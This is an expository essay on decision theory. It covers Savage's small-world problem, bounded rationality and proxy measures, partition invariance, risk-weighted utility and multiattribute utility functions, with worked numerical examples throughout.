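# Simplified world models and proxy measures in reasoning about utility

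## Why can't whole states of the world be compared directly?

Decision theory is the study of how people and organisations choose between actions, and how they ought to choose. Under expected utility theory, its standard account of choice under uncertainty, a rational person considers how good each possible result of an action would be, weights it by its probability, and takes the action with the highest average. Taken literally, this requires considering everything the person cares about and every way the world might turn out, which nobody can do. People instead use simplified models of the world, which leave out most of the detail, and proxies, which are measurable variables that stand in for something harder to measure, as a test score does for education. Some of these simplifications don't change how the options rank, but others put a bad option first.

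### A decision in a small table

The chapter *Decision Problems* begins with a person who has an appointment. If she walks, she will arrive a little late. If she takes the bus, she will arrive early in light traffic but very late in heavy traffic, perhaps so late that she loses the appointment.

Walking and taking the bus are her acts. A state of the world describes how things are, and here it covers only the traffic. An outcome, which many authors call a consequence, is what results from an act in a given state. She gives each state a probability, which measures how likely she thinks it is, and each outcome a utility, a number for how good she finds it.

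| Act | Light traffic (probability 0.5) | Heavy traffic (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Early, buys a ticket: 3 | Very late, buys a ticket: 0 | 1.5 |
| Walk | A little late, no ticket: 1 | A little late, no ticket: 1 | 1 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an act A with outcomes A₁ to Aₙ in states S₁ to Sₙ, the formula is

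EU(A) = P(S₁) × U(A₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(Aₙ).

The bus has an expected utility of (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.5, and walking has a certain utility of 1, so she should take the bus. If she thought heavy traffic had a probability of 0.8, the bus's expected utility would be 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and she should walk. Walking is the better choice whenever heavy traffic is more than two-thirds likely. The unit and zero point of the scale are arbitrary. Adding ten to every utility in the first case gives 11.5 for the bus and 11 for walking, so she should still take the bus.

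The calculation is easy because the table includes so little. It has no column for rain or for the chance that the person she is meeting is also running late. "Light traffic" covers many different mornings, including some when the bus breaks down.

### Savage's states and the single decision

Most later work on the theory descends from the statistician Leonard Savage's version. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) defined a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". By "the world" he meant whatever the person is uncertain about, which can be small. If the question is which eggs in a dozen are rotten, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states, because each egg is either rotten or not. His broadest example is the entire past, present and future history of the universe. Savage acknowledged the temptation to use that one world for every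 problem but decided against it, mainly because he found the idea too vague, and doubted that anyone could make it precise without losing its universality.

Complete descriptions of states are needed because Savage defined an act as a function that assigns one outcome to each state. Each state must therefore be detailed enough to determine the outcome of every act. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If he does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet, "the egg is rotten" does not determine what happens when he breaks it into the bowl. Savage's solution was to include the answer to that question in the description of the state, which gives four states instead of two. This solution works in general, but every further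 yes-or-no question doubles the number of states.

Savage dealt with later choices in a similar way. A cook who ruins the omelet must decide what to have for breakfast instead, which looks like a second decision. Savage folded it into the first by letting the cook choose among whole plans, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Anyone who follows this reasoning to its end arrives at a single decision, in which a person chooses once and for all how to live, with a provision for every contingency. (Savage added that he was not imagining newborn babies making the choice. It belongs to someone mature enough to make it, and covers life from then on.)

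Leonard Savage did not think anyone could compare whole states of the world directly. He called the idea "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond what humans can do, and he thought people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. He still kept it as an ideal because he thought people could apply it inside small worlds, which are simplified problems that ignore most distinctions between states.

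### How fast the states multiply

Suppose the person with the appointment lists 20 attributes, which are components of a state that affect its value. Each is either present or absent, such as rain, roadworks, or a working lift at the other end. This gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. She needs a probability for each state and a utility for the outcome of each act in that state. With two acts, that makes 3,145,728 numbers. At ten seconds a number, working day and night, she would finish in 364 days. With 30 attributes, she would need more than a thousand years. Even these figures are too low, because some attributes, such as temperature and delay, come in degrees.

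Whole plans are even harder to compare than whole states. If she could check all 20 attributes before setting out, a plan would have to assign "bus" or "walk" to each of the 1,048,576 combinations she might find. There are 2^1,048,576 such plans, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

Nobody would fill in such a table cell by cell. If she assumes that the attributes are independent of one another, she needs only 20 probabilities and can calculate all the others by multiplication. But that assumption may be wrong, and it is wrong here because rain makes heavy traffic more likely.

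### Listing, predicting and valuing

The number of possible states is only one obstacle to comparing them. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, an early work by the economist Herbert Simon, sets out what the classical theory requires of a person making a choice. She must be able to specify exactly what the outcomes are, attach definite probabilities to them, and rank every outcome against every other. A person can fail to meet any one of these requirements while meeting the other two.

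In chess, almost all the difficulty lies in listing the possibilities. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and players easily rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. But Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Listing is harder outside games because nobody supplies the rules. The count of 1,048,576 depends on the 20 attributes being the right ones, and Simon observed that the classical scheme has no room for unanticipated consequences.

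Modica (1991) made this the starting point of a different theory in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*. His decision-maker adds every distinction she can think of and then stops, suspecting that she has missed something. She cannot see her model as a simplification of a complete one, because she does not know what the complete one contains. Modica also quoted a letter in which Savage conceded that an ultimate analysis of outcomes "might seem desirable, but probably it does not exist". If that is right, more time alone would not make a full list possible.

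Prediction can be difficult even when the states are easy to list and their outcomes easy to value. In the bus table, for example, the person may have no idea how likely heavy traffic is. *Decision Problems* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Someone who has no information about the weather, or cannot understand the information she has, gains little from describing her choice in terms of rain and no rain, even if rain matters a great deal to it. Savage's ideal person is perfectly logical, so he is never uncertain about a mathematical question that logic can settle, such as what a given digit of π is. Real people have to predict without all the facts and without finishing all the relevant calculations.

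Even with a complete list and excellent forecasts, a person may be unable to value the outcomes. In another case from *Decision Problems*, a person is deciding whether to buy health insurance. How much she values a given income, with or without the policy, can depend on her health. The same income may be worth more to her when she is ill, because she has to pay for services she can no longer provide for herself, or less, because she gets less enjoyment from money. To assign a stable utility to an outcome, she would have to describe it in more detail, including the help she could expect from family and friends, the services the state provides, and her own state of mind. According to the chapter, people can rarely do this.

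The three difficulties need different remedies. A faster computer can work through a longer list, and better traffic data will improve a forecast, but neither will determine how much lateness is worth the price of a ticket.

### Bounded rationality

Simon's classic response to these limits, now called bounded rationality, studies how people (or other organisms) choose when their information and capacity to calculate are limited. He found a "complete lack of evidence" that people facing choices of any complexity perform the computations the classical theory describes, and he proposed to examine the shortcuts they seem to use instead.

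One simplification is to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and to look for an act that is sure to lead to a satisfactory one. Simon's example is a man selling his house who decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. This rule counts both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory, although $25,000 is better. Simon's answer was that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller only needs a rule for accepting or refusing the current one. In chess, a player can similarly search for a move that leads to clearly won positions, without grading every position on a fine scale. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Two positions and a rough estimate are thin evidence about chess in general, but the gap between 100 and 10²⁴ is so wide that it would remain large even if the estimate were far off.

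Much later, in his Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two approaches that practical model-builders had taken. Some simplify the world until a computer can find the best option in the simplified model. Others settle for an option that is good enough, which Simon called "satisficing", and can then keep more of the real world in the model.

### Three ways to simplify

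People can group states that differ only in ways that don't matter to them. If a cook cares only about the one brown egg in Savage's dozen, he can work with two states, "the brown egg is rotten" and "the brown egg is good", each covering 2,048 of the original 4,096. These two states still include every possibility, but they don't distinguish between cases that differ only in the other eleven eggs. He loses nothing by this if the brown egg is the only one he will cook.

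They can also split utility into parts. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, describes a dinner guest with a weight problem whose host offers another slice of cake. The guest can consider the immediate pleasure for himself and the host separately from the later risk of obesity and ill health. Each judgement is simpler than judging the slice as a whole, though he must still weigh the two against each other. Splitting utility saves far more work in larger problems. If each of 20 yes-or-no attributes adds its own fixed amount to the total, 20 numbers determine the utility of all 1,048,576 states, up to the arbitrary zero point. This requires that no attribute's contribution depend on the others, a strong condition that does not hold for income in the earlier insurance case.

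People can also replace the value with a measurable variable. Someone who wants to be healthy may count her steps, because a phone can count steps and nothing can measure her health as a single figure. She is then judging her step count and relying on its connection to her health, whereas the cook and the dinner guest are still judging the thing they care about, in less detail or in pieces.

In practice, people combine these three simplifications. For example, someone who judges their health by their step count groups together all states of the body reached after the same number of steps, considers exercise separately from diet and sleep, and uses the count as a proxy for health.

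In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth contrasts broad and narrow utility functions. He represents a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that affects how good things are. People can change these numbers by acting, whereas in Savage's framework the person choosing is uncertain about the state but cannot change it. A broad utility function depends on many of these attributes. It is a plausible measure of what people value because it is so detailed, but that detail also means they usually cannot write it down or calculate with it. A narrow utility function depends on only a few attributes, such as money. Anyone can write one down, but for most people it is not a plausible account of what they care about. Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone trying to apply decision theory.

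The bus table shows what a narrow function can miss. Suppose the person with the appointment measures utility only by money spent on the journey, which leaves out the appointment. The bus costs the price of a ticket in both states and walking costs nothing, so walking scores higher however light the traffic is likely to be.

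## When does a small model of the world give the same verdict as a complete one?

A table like the one for the bus is useful only if the details it leaves out would not have changed the ranking. Savage discussed this problem tentatively in section 5.5 of his book. He imagined a grand world, an idealised decision problem that includes everything the person cares about, and asked when a small world made from it would lead to the same choices. He admitted that he was writing about the grand world "tongue in cheek", and that he used this method for want of a better one.

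### Jones buys a car

In Savage's example, a man named Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money and go without a car. The simplest analysis treats these options as three sure things and uses no probabilities, although the value of each depends on events he can't foresee. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan, and is worth that drawback only if he gets the long holiday in a warm place he hopes for. He would not buy either car if he expected someone in his family to fall ill and need the money. If he feared high inflation, he would be glad to own almost anything durable.

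"The convertible" is therefore shorthand for a gamble over all the ways Jones's life with the car might go. Savage concluded that a truly sure outcome is an idealisation that perhaps nobody can approximate well. In a small world, people treat uncertain prospects as if they were sure outcomes.

To make this exact, Savage offered Jones a choice of lottery tickets. The prizes are the sedan, the convertible, a thousand dollars, or nothing, and even "nothing" has an uncertain result, because life without a car can go well or badly. Savage divided the states of the grand world into non-overlapping groups and treated each group as a single state of the small world. For Jones, a small-world state specifies which prize each ticket wins, and covers every possible future for his health, the weather and prices. Savage used a few grand-world acts, such as owning the convertible, as the small world's outcomes.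 Accepting a ticket is a small-world act, which assigns one of these outcomes to each group.

The value of a ticket is the sum, over all the prizes, of

P(the ticket wins the prize) × E(value of the prize, given that the ticket wins it),

where E stands for the expected value across the grand-world states. The condition "given that the ticket wins it" is easy to overlook. Jones can drop it only if winning the convertible has no connection with how much the convertible is worth.

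### Microcosms and pseudo-microcosms

Savage's theory rests on seven postulates about preferences, one of which rules out circular preferences. Anyone who satisfies all seven chooses as if she assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and maximised expected utility. Savage called a small world that satisfies the postulates a pseudo-microcosm. It is a real microcosm if its probabilities also match those of the grand world, and the utility of each small-world outcome is its expected utility in the grand world.

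Savage found, to his surprise, that the utilities match in every pseudo-microcosm but the probabilities may not. He proved this with a mathematical example, but invented figures for Jones show the same problem. Suppose next summer is equally likely to be sunny or dull. The convertible is worth 9 to Jones in a sunny summer and 3 in a dull one, so it is worth 6 on average, and having no car is worth 0 in both. One ticket wins the convertible if the summer is sunny. Another has a 0.6 probability of winning it on the spin of a wheel.

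If Jones treats the convertible as a sure outcome worth 6, he values the sunny-summer ticket at 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the wheel ticket at 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so he chooses the wheel ticket. But the sunny-summer ticket wins a convertible only in good weather, so its true value is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. He has picked the worse ticket, although his probabilities and his average are both correct.

Suppose Jones skips the calculation and simply follows his true preferences. His choices will then satisfy the postulates, but they will give a false picture of what he believes. He values the sunny-summer ticket at three-quarters of a convertible, so he bets as if a sunny summer had a probability of 0.75. Savage's formula for this apparent probability, Q, of an event B is

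Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g, given B) / E(h − g),

where P is the person's real probability and h is a better prize than g. For Jones, this is 0.5 × 9/6 = 0.75. Q equals P only if the average advantage of h over g is the same whether or not B happens. A small world is a microcosm when this holds for every pair of prizes and every event in it.

Savage called this test "unsatisfactory" because he saw no way to apply it "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Jones would have to work out what the convertible is worth across all the grand-world states in each group, which is the work he adopted the small world to avoid. Savage found that, if the postulates hold, a person needs to check only one pair of prizes that differ in value. A pair whose values are the same in every state would pass automatically, but such prizes are the truly sure outcomes that he doubted anyone could find. He credited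 a conversation with Francesco Brambilla for persuading him of this point, which he had been reluctant to accept.

Savage felt that people were unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, though he called his failure to find a usable test "ground for caution". His clearest safe case was a lottery with numbered tickets drawn from a drum, because the numbers drawn don't affect what a car is worth to an ordinary person. This independence is harder to find outside lotteries, because people often buy things, such as convertibles and umbrellas, expecting them to be especially valuable if certain events happen.

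### The right number for a group

Suppose an act has three possible outcomes, with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and someone combines outcomes 1 and 2 into a group G. The group's probability is p₁ + p₂. For the act to keep the same expected utility, the group's utility U(G) has to satisfy

(p₁ + p₂) × U(G) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂,

so U(G) = (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) / (p₁ + p₂).

A small model that groups outcomes together gives the same verdict as a complete one if it assigns each group the average of its members' utilities, weighted by how likely each member is if the group occurs. This holds for any number of outcomes, and for combining groups into larger groups. Philosophers call expected utility theory partition invariant because the way the possibilities are divided into groups, called a partition, makes no difference as long as the averages are right.

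*Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) uses a gamble with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a probability of 1/3. Its expected utility is 1. If we combine the two worst outcomes into one, that outcome has a probability of 2/3 and an average utility of 1/2, and the expected utility is still (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 2) = 1.

Partition invariance is why "a little late, no ticket" can stand for thousands of different late arrivals in the bus table. But someone still has to supply the average. Nobody calculates it by listing every late arrival, so people have to judge it directly, and a bad judgement will make the table wrong. (Plans with many steps need more than correct averages, because the members of a group must also lead to similar futures.)

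Partition invariance also doesn't help when states are missing from the list, because a state that belongs to no group is not included in any average. Savage made small worlds by neglecting distinctions between states, and considered leaving states out only when the person regards them as virtually impossible. The economist Franz Dietrich similarly distinguishes awareness that is too coarse from awareness that is not exhaustive.

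### Risk-weighted expected utility

Some rival theories are not partition invariant. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed one of them, risk-weighted expected utility, for people who care about the spread of a gamble's outcomes as well as their average. To apply it, a person orders the outcomes from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst one, the least she can get. She then adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. Ordinary expected utility uses that probability itself as the weight. Buchak's main example is r(p) = p², which makes a person cautious by shrinking every probability between 0 and 1.

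In Thoma and Weisberg's gamble, the probability of getting at least 1 is 2/3, and the probability of getting 2 is 1/3. The gamble's risk-weighted value is therefore

0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9.

Now combine the outcomes 0 and 1. Each is equally likely within the group, so the group's own risk-weighted value is 0 + (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4. The gamble now offers 1/4 with a probability of 2/3, or 2 with a probability of 1/3, and its value is

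1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 1/4 + 7/36 = 4/9.

This difference can change a decision. Someone choosing between the gamble and a sure utility of 1/2 should take the gamble if she describes it in full, but refuse it if she combines the two worst outcomes. The effect also depends on which outcomes she groups, since combining the two best would leave the value at 5/9.

Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to final outcomes, which people must describe in enough detail to include everything they care about. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this weakens the case for the theory, because the examples that make it attractive are small-world examples. They concentrate on the most famous one, the Allais paradox, which involves four gambles:

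| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| D | 89% | 11% | 0% |

Most people prefer $1 million for certain (A) to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing (B). Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million (C) to an 11% chance of $1 million (D). Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, because moving from A to B and moving from D to C both replace an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and an extra 1% chance of nothing. Buchak's theory can accommodate both. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the risk function is r(p) = p², then A has a value of 1 and B 0.9901, while C has a value of 0.02 and D 0.0121.

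These figures treat $1 million as a sure outcome, but a millionaire can still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the prize's utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. This spread is narrow, since the million moves the centre by five standard deviations. With the same r, B now scores higher than A (0.900 against 0.887), and C still scores higher than D (−0.073 against −0.079). Someone maximising ordinary expected utility with these utilities would also choose B and C, so the theory no longer explains the Allais preferences.

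Thoma and Weisberg also tried other powers of p, up to the tenth, and found none that restored the Allais preferences at this standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 worked, but a person with such a narrow spread would have to be almost completely certain that bad luck would not cancel out the million. Even p² is very cautious, because someone who used it would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. Thoma and Weisberg then narrowed the spread for larger prizes, to allow for the financial security that money brings, and again only very specific combinations worked. They acknowledge that other risk functions or more realistic models might do better, so they have not proved that no plausible model exists, but Buchak's supporters still need to find one.

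One reply is that people may choose their own level of detail. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that evaluating risks requires some kind of closure. Wherever a person sets her horizon, she treats the outcomes there as "black boxes" whose contents don't matter to her evaluation. On this view, the million is a final outcome for her if she sees it as one. Thoma and Weisberg answer that she will care about the contents in other decisions, such as when comparing interest rates or worrying that a disease will stop her enjoying the money. What she ultimately values would then change from one decision to the next, which they suspect most decision theorists would not accept.

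Thoma and Weisberg think that people who have to use small worlds because their time is limited, as a supporter of Buchak might instead argue, should use ordinary expected utility. Buchak notes that, under some plausible assumptions, her theory and expected utility recommend nearly the same choices in the grand world, and only expected utility gives the same answers after grouping.

### When a policy changes the mix

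Even under expected utility theory, a group's average utility can be right for one act and wrong for another. Suppose a government treats all employed people as one group when it compares two policies. Good jobs have a utility of 10, bad jobs 4, and unemployment 0. Half of today's jobs are good, so the government gives employment a utility of 7. Under policy A, 80% of people have jobs, and half of those jobs are good. Under policy B, 95% have jobs, but only 10% of those jobs are good.

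| Policy | Good job | Bad job | No job | Score if "employed" is always 7 | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| B | 9.5% | 85.5% | 5% | 6.65 | 4.37 |

The government chooses B, which is worse. Its figure of 7 is correct for policy A, but the average job under policy B is worth only 4.6. The probabilities in the formula for U(G) depend on the act, so a single number per group works for every act only if no act changes the mix within the group or all its members are equally good.

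In Savage's terms, a small-world outcome has to be the same grand-world act wherever it appears, as the convertible is the same car whichever ticket wins it. The government's model doesn't meet this requirement, because it uses "employed" as one name for two different gambles, being employed under policy A and being employed under policy B.

The government can correct the error by listing good and bad jobs separately, or by using a different average for each policy. Either way, it needs information about job quality that it can't get from the employment rate, but that information doesn't have to be perfect. If g is the share of policy B's jobs that are good, the policy's true value is 0.95 × (4 + 6g), which is higher than policy A's 5.6 whenever g is above about 32%. If 40% of the jobs were good, policy B would be worth 6.08, so the government would be right to choose it even though the fixed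 score of 6.65 would still be too high. The risk of choosing the wrong policy grows if officials search for whatever policy raises the employment rate most, which is a common way for a proxy to fail.

### Connections between small worlds

People make many decisions at once, and a small world built for one of them leaves out the others. Suppose a farmer's crop earns $200 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and the two are equally likely. Her utility is the square root of her total money. She can choose one of three free tickets. One pays $100 in a wet year, one pays $100 in a dry year, and one pays $100 if a coin lands heads. In a small world that contains only the tickets, all three are equally good, because each has a 50% chance of paying $100. Once we include the crop, her expected utility is 8.66 with the wet-year ticket, 10.37 with the coin ticket and 12.07 with the dry-year ticket.

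In *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, Bordley and Hazen (1992) found that Savage's axioms make it optimal to maximise expected utility in a small world only if the lotteries in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. Without independence, the axioms lead to a nonlinear model whose special cases include several well-known alternatives to expected utility, such as scoring a gamble by its average and variance, or allowing for elation and disappointment. Some choices that look irrational in a small world may therefore be reasonable in a larger one. But this explanation requires a real connection between the worlds, which an ordinary lottery lacks because the numbers drawn are unrelated to the rest of a person's life.

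It can also be hard to find out whether someone believes two small worlds are connected. *Uncertainty from the small to the large* (2021) considers an observer who sees a person make two separate decisions, but never sees her bet on both at once. The observer can work out her beliefs within each small world and how much she values each pair of prizes. But if the values of the two prizes add up, her beliefs about the connection don't affect any act's expected utility, so the observer can't infer them from her choices.

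In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) consider a person who is at first unaware of some possibilities and becomes aware of them over time. They describe her world as a list of true-or-false propositions. Nature settles some, such as whether a hurricane hits Galveston, and she settles others, such as whether she buys flood insurance for her house in Houston. They ask when her best choice among the options she knows about would also be part of the best choice in the full problem.

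They give two conditions that are sufficient together. The events she has considered must be independent of those she hasn't, and her total utility U must combine the value v of the part she has considered with the value w of the rest in the form

U = v + w + kvw,

where k is a constant and both 1 + kv and 1 + kw are always positive. The condition works because the equation can be rewritten as

1 + kU = (1 + kv) × (1 + kw).

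When the two parts are independent, the expected value of this product is the product of the two expected values, so she can choose the best option for her own part without knowing anything about the rest. If k is 0, the values add up and the events don't need to be independent.

A small model gives the same verdict as a complete one if a person's willingness to take a given bet doesn't depend on how much money she already has, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion, and the rest of her finances are independent of the bet's outcome. The farmer with the tickets meets neither condition. If the homeowner in Houston meets both, she can decide about flood insurance without considering the rest of her finances. But if the same hurricane would also close down her employer, insurance is worth more than her small model suggests.

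Grant and Quiggin show that under these conditions her decisions are also "sequentially consistent": when she learns of new possibilities and reconsiders an old decision, setting aside any information she received after making it, she still thinks it was the best choice. But while Jones could ask himself whether sunny weather affects the value of a convertible, nobody can check whether a hurricane is independent of something they have never thought of. Grant and Quiggin add that this limit matters more for formal analysis than for rules of thumb, because a formal model can usually include only a few propositions, while a rule of thumb can loosely consider many.

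### How much a small-world analysis can establish

In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore argues that Bayesian decision theory, the modern form of Savage's theory, is valid only in a small world. He bases the distinction between small and large worlds on two proverbs that Savage quoted, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". A world is small if a person can always look before she leaps, and large if there are some bridges she can't cross until she comes to them. He thinks we need a different theory for large worlds.

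Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, contrast small-world and large-world problems. A manufacturer who wants to use as little tin as possible for a 12-ounce soup can has a small-world problem, and can find the best design with geometry. An aircraft manufacturer designing a flight control system has a large-world problem, because the operating conditions are so complex and uncertain that there may be no response it can call optimal.

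These authors use "small world" more strictly than Savage did in section 5.5. For him, any grouping of grand-world states produced one, even if nobody could think it through. By their standard, even a picnic would be a large-world problem, since Savage thought nobody could plan one completely. He believed that choosing small worlds took judgement and experience, and that there was no complete set of rules for it. On this view, people make their small worlds, and even the soup can is a small-world problem only because the manufacturer has decided to consider only how much tin it uses. The can that uses the least tin for its volume is as tall as it is wide, but many real soup cans are taller, presumably because their makers care about other things too.

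Binmore would probably not count Jones's decision as a small world. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, identifies three kinds of uncertainty that don't fit a small world, and Jones could face all of them. He may be unable to give high inflation a single probability (ambiguity). He may not know how the convertible would hold up even if he knew which state on his list was the true one (option uncertainty). His list may also leave out something important, such as a new tax on cars (state space uncertainty). Drechsler shows that people who dislike option uncertainty, and see none in their present situation, will tend to keep things as they are. If Jones dislikes option uncertainty and sees none in keeping his thousand dollars, he has a reason to keep them.

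Another response is to use the small model but trust it less. In Modica's theory, a person distinguishes between an outcome and an act that seems to guarantee it, because she suspects that she has overlooked something. The act's value is closer to a neutral point than the outcome's, and how much closer depends on how much she trusts her model. If the neutral point is 5 and her trust is 0.9, an act that seems to guarantee an outcome worth 10 is worth 5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9.5. An act that seems to guarantee an outcome worth 0 is worth 0.5, since it might turn out better than she expects.

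Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, rejects the idea that a small world is a piece of a complete one. He thinks people construct their small worlds, along with their probabilities and preferences. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy, which compares the person's decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is close for Jones's wheel ticket but much weaker for the purchase of the convertible, where nobody has fixed the odds or the prizes. Sometimes a different kind of argument is better, and Jones might do better to ask friends who own a convertible.

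If Shafer is right, there may be no complete set of preferences for a small model to match. Jones could still discover his mistake with the tickets just by asking what the convertible would be worth in a sunny summer and in a dull one, which means comparing his small world with a slightly larger one.

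## How can the components of a state be combined into one number?

Even in a small world, outcomes usually differ in several attributes. One job pays more, another has longer holidays, and a third is nearer home. Expected utility theory still requires a single number for each outcome. Multiattribute utility theory is a set of methods for building that number from simpler judgements about the attributes. Its standard textbook is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

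Abbas (2010) explains in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* that a person with only a few outcomes to evaluate can do without these methods. The person compares each outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and adjusts the chance of getting the best until the outcome and the gamble are equally good to them. If a job is as good to them as a 0.7 chance of the best job and a 0.3 chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7.

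With many attributes this becomes impossible, because the number of outcomes grows as fast as the number of states did in the first section. Each judgement also gets harder. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) point out in *Multiattribute Utility Theory* that a buyer can easily compare two computers that differ only in brand, but struggles when they also differ in processor, hard drive, screen, memory and price. The theory relies on assumptions about independence to replace hard comparisons with easy ones.

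### Testing for independence

Suppose a person is choosing between jobs that differ in salary ($40,000 to $100,000), holidays (two to six weeks a year) and commute (ten to ninety minutes).

Salary and holidays are preferentially independent of the journey if her trade-offs between the two don't depend on how long the journey is. An analyst could test this without bringing in uncertain outcomes by asking her, "How much salary would you give up for an extra week's holiday if the journey took ten minutes? Would your answer change if it took ninety?"

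Salary is utility independent of the other attributes if her choices among gambles on salary don't depend on the levels of the others. To test this, we can ask her, "With two weeks' holiday, what certain salary would be as good as an even chance of $40,000 or $100,000? What about with six weeks?" The assumption holds if she gives roughly the same answer, such as $60,000, each time. Abdellaoui and Gonzales recommend asking at three evenly spaced levels of the other attribute. Abbas warns that the assumption is strong for health and wealth, since it means that a person's attitude to financial gambles stays the same however ill she is. It might well fail for the person buying health insurance in the first section.

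Additive independence is stricter still. Salary and holidays are additively independent if she cares only about how likely each level of each attribute is, and not about which levels occur together. To test this, the analyst offers her two gambles:

- an even chance of the highest salary with the longest holidays, or the lowest salary with the shortest holidays;
- an even chance of the highest salary with the shortest holidays, or the lowest salary with the longest holidays.

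Both gambles give her a 50% chance of the high salary and a 50% chance of the long holidays, so she should be indifferent between them, but many people would not be. Someone who thinks money is of little use without time to spend it will prefer the first gamble, and someone who mainly wants to avoid a job with neither benefit will prefer the second.

### Additive and multiplicative functions

Let uᵢ be the utility of attribute i considered alone, running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. Let the weight kᵢ be the utility of an outcome in which attribute i is at its best level and all the others are at their worst. If the attributes are additively independent, the utility of an outcome is

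u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ,

and the weights sum to 1. This additive form is correct only if the separate probabilities of each attribute's levels settle every choice, a result that Nahas (1977), in *Preference Modeling of Utility Surfaces*, credits to Peter Fishburn.

Weaker conditions lead to a more flexible formula, the multiplicative form:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁) × (1 + Kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

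The constant K measures how the attributes interact. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) gives conditions under which a utility function of three or more attributes must be either additive or multiplicative. The analyst picks one attribute, such as salary. The conditions are met if each pair of salary and another attribute is preferentially independent of the remaining attributes, and salary alone is utility independent of all the others. With only two attributes, each has to be utility independent of the other.

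The two-attribute case shows where the formula comes from. If salary and holidays are each utility independent of the other, changing one can only stretch or shift the utility curve for the other. The only functions with this property are sums of a constant, a multiple of u₁, a multiple of u₂ and a multiple of u₁ × u₂. Once the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, the weights determine everything else.

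The analyst therefore never has to ask about K. When every attribute is at its best level, the formula becomes

1 + K = (1 + Kk₁) × (1 + Kk₂) × … × (1 + Kkₙ),

which she can solve. If the weights sum to 1, K is 0 and the function is additive. If they sum to less than 1, K is positive, and if they sum to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0.

The additive and multiplicative forms require far fewer judgements than a full table of outcomes. For ten attributes with five levels each, the person judges the three middle levels of each attribute, which makes 30 judgements, and then the weights. The multiplicative form has ten weights to judge, for a total of 40 judgements, and the additive form needs 39 because the last weight follows from the others. A full table has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 outcomes, and the person would have to judge all of them except the best and the worst. A more general version, the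 multilinear form, covers cases in which each attribute is utility independent of the rest but groups of attributes may not be. It has a separate interaction constant for every combination of two or more attributes, which makes 1,013 constants for ten attributes.

Abbas objects to the simplest additive function, a weighted sum of raw amounts, because it fixes a single rate of exchange between attributes. His example is wealth and air. The amount of money that would make up for losing some air depends on how much air a person has left. A curved function for each attribute solves part of this problem, since it can make the first litre of air worth far more than the thousandth. But an additive function would still count extra wealth as equally valuable to someone with no air and someone with plenty.

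### A case with weights of 0.5 and 0.3

Suppose the person choosing a job gives the highest salary with the shortest holidays a utility of 0.5, and the lowest salary with the longest holidays a utility of 0.3. (Her journey to work is the same in every job.) Each attribute is utility independent of the other. Then

1 + K = (1 + 0.5K) × (1 + 0.3K) = 1 + 0.8K + 0.15K²,

so 0.2 = 0.15K and K = 4/3. Her utility function is

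u = 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂.

| | Longest holidays | Shortest holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Highest salary | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest salary | 0.3 | 0 |

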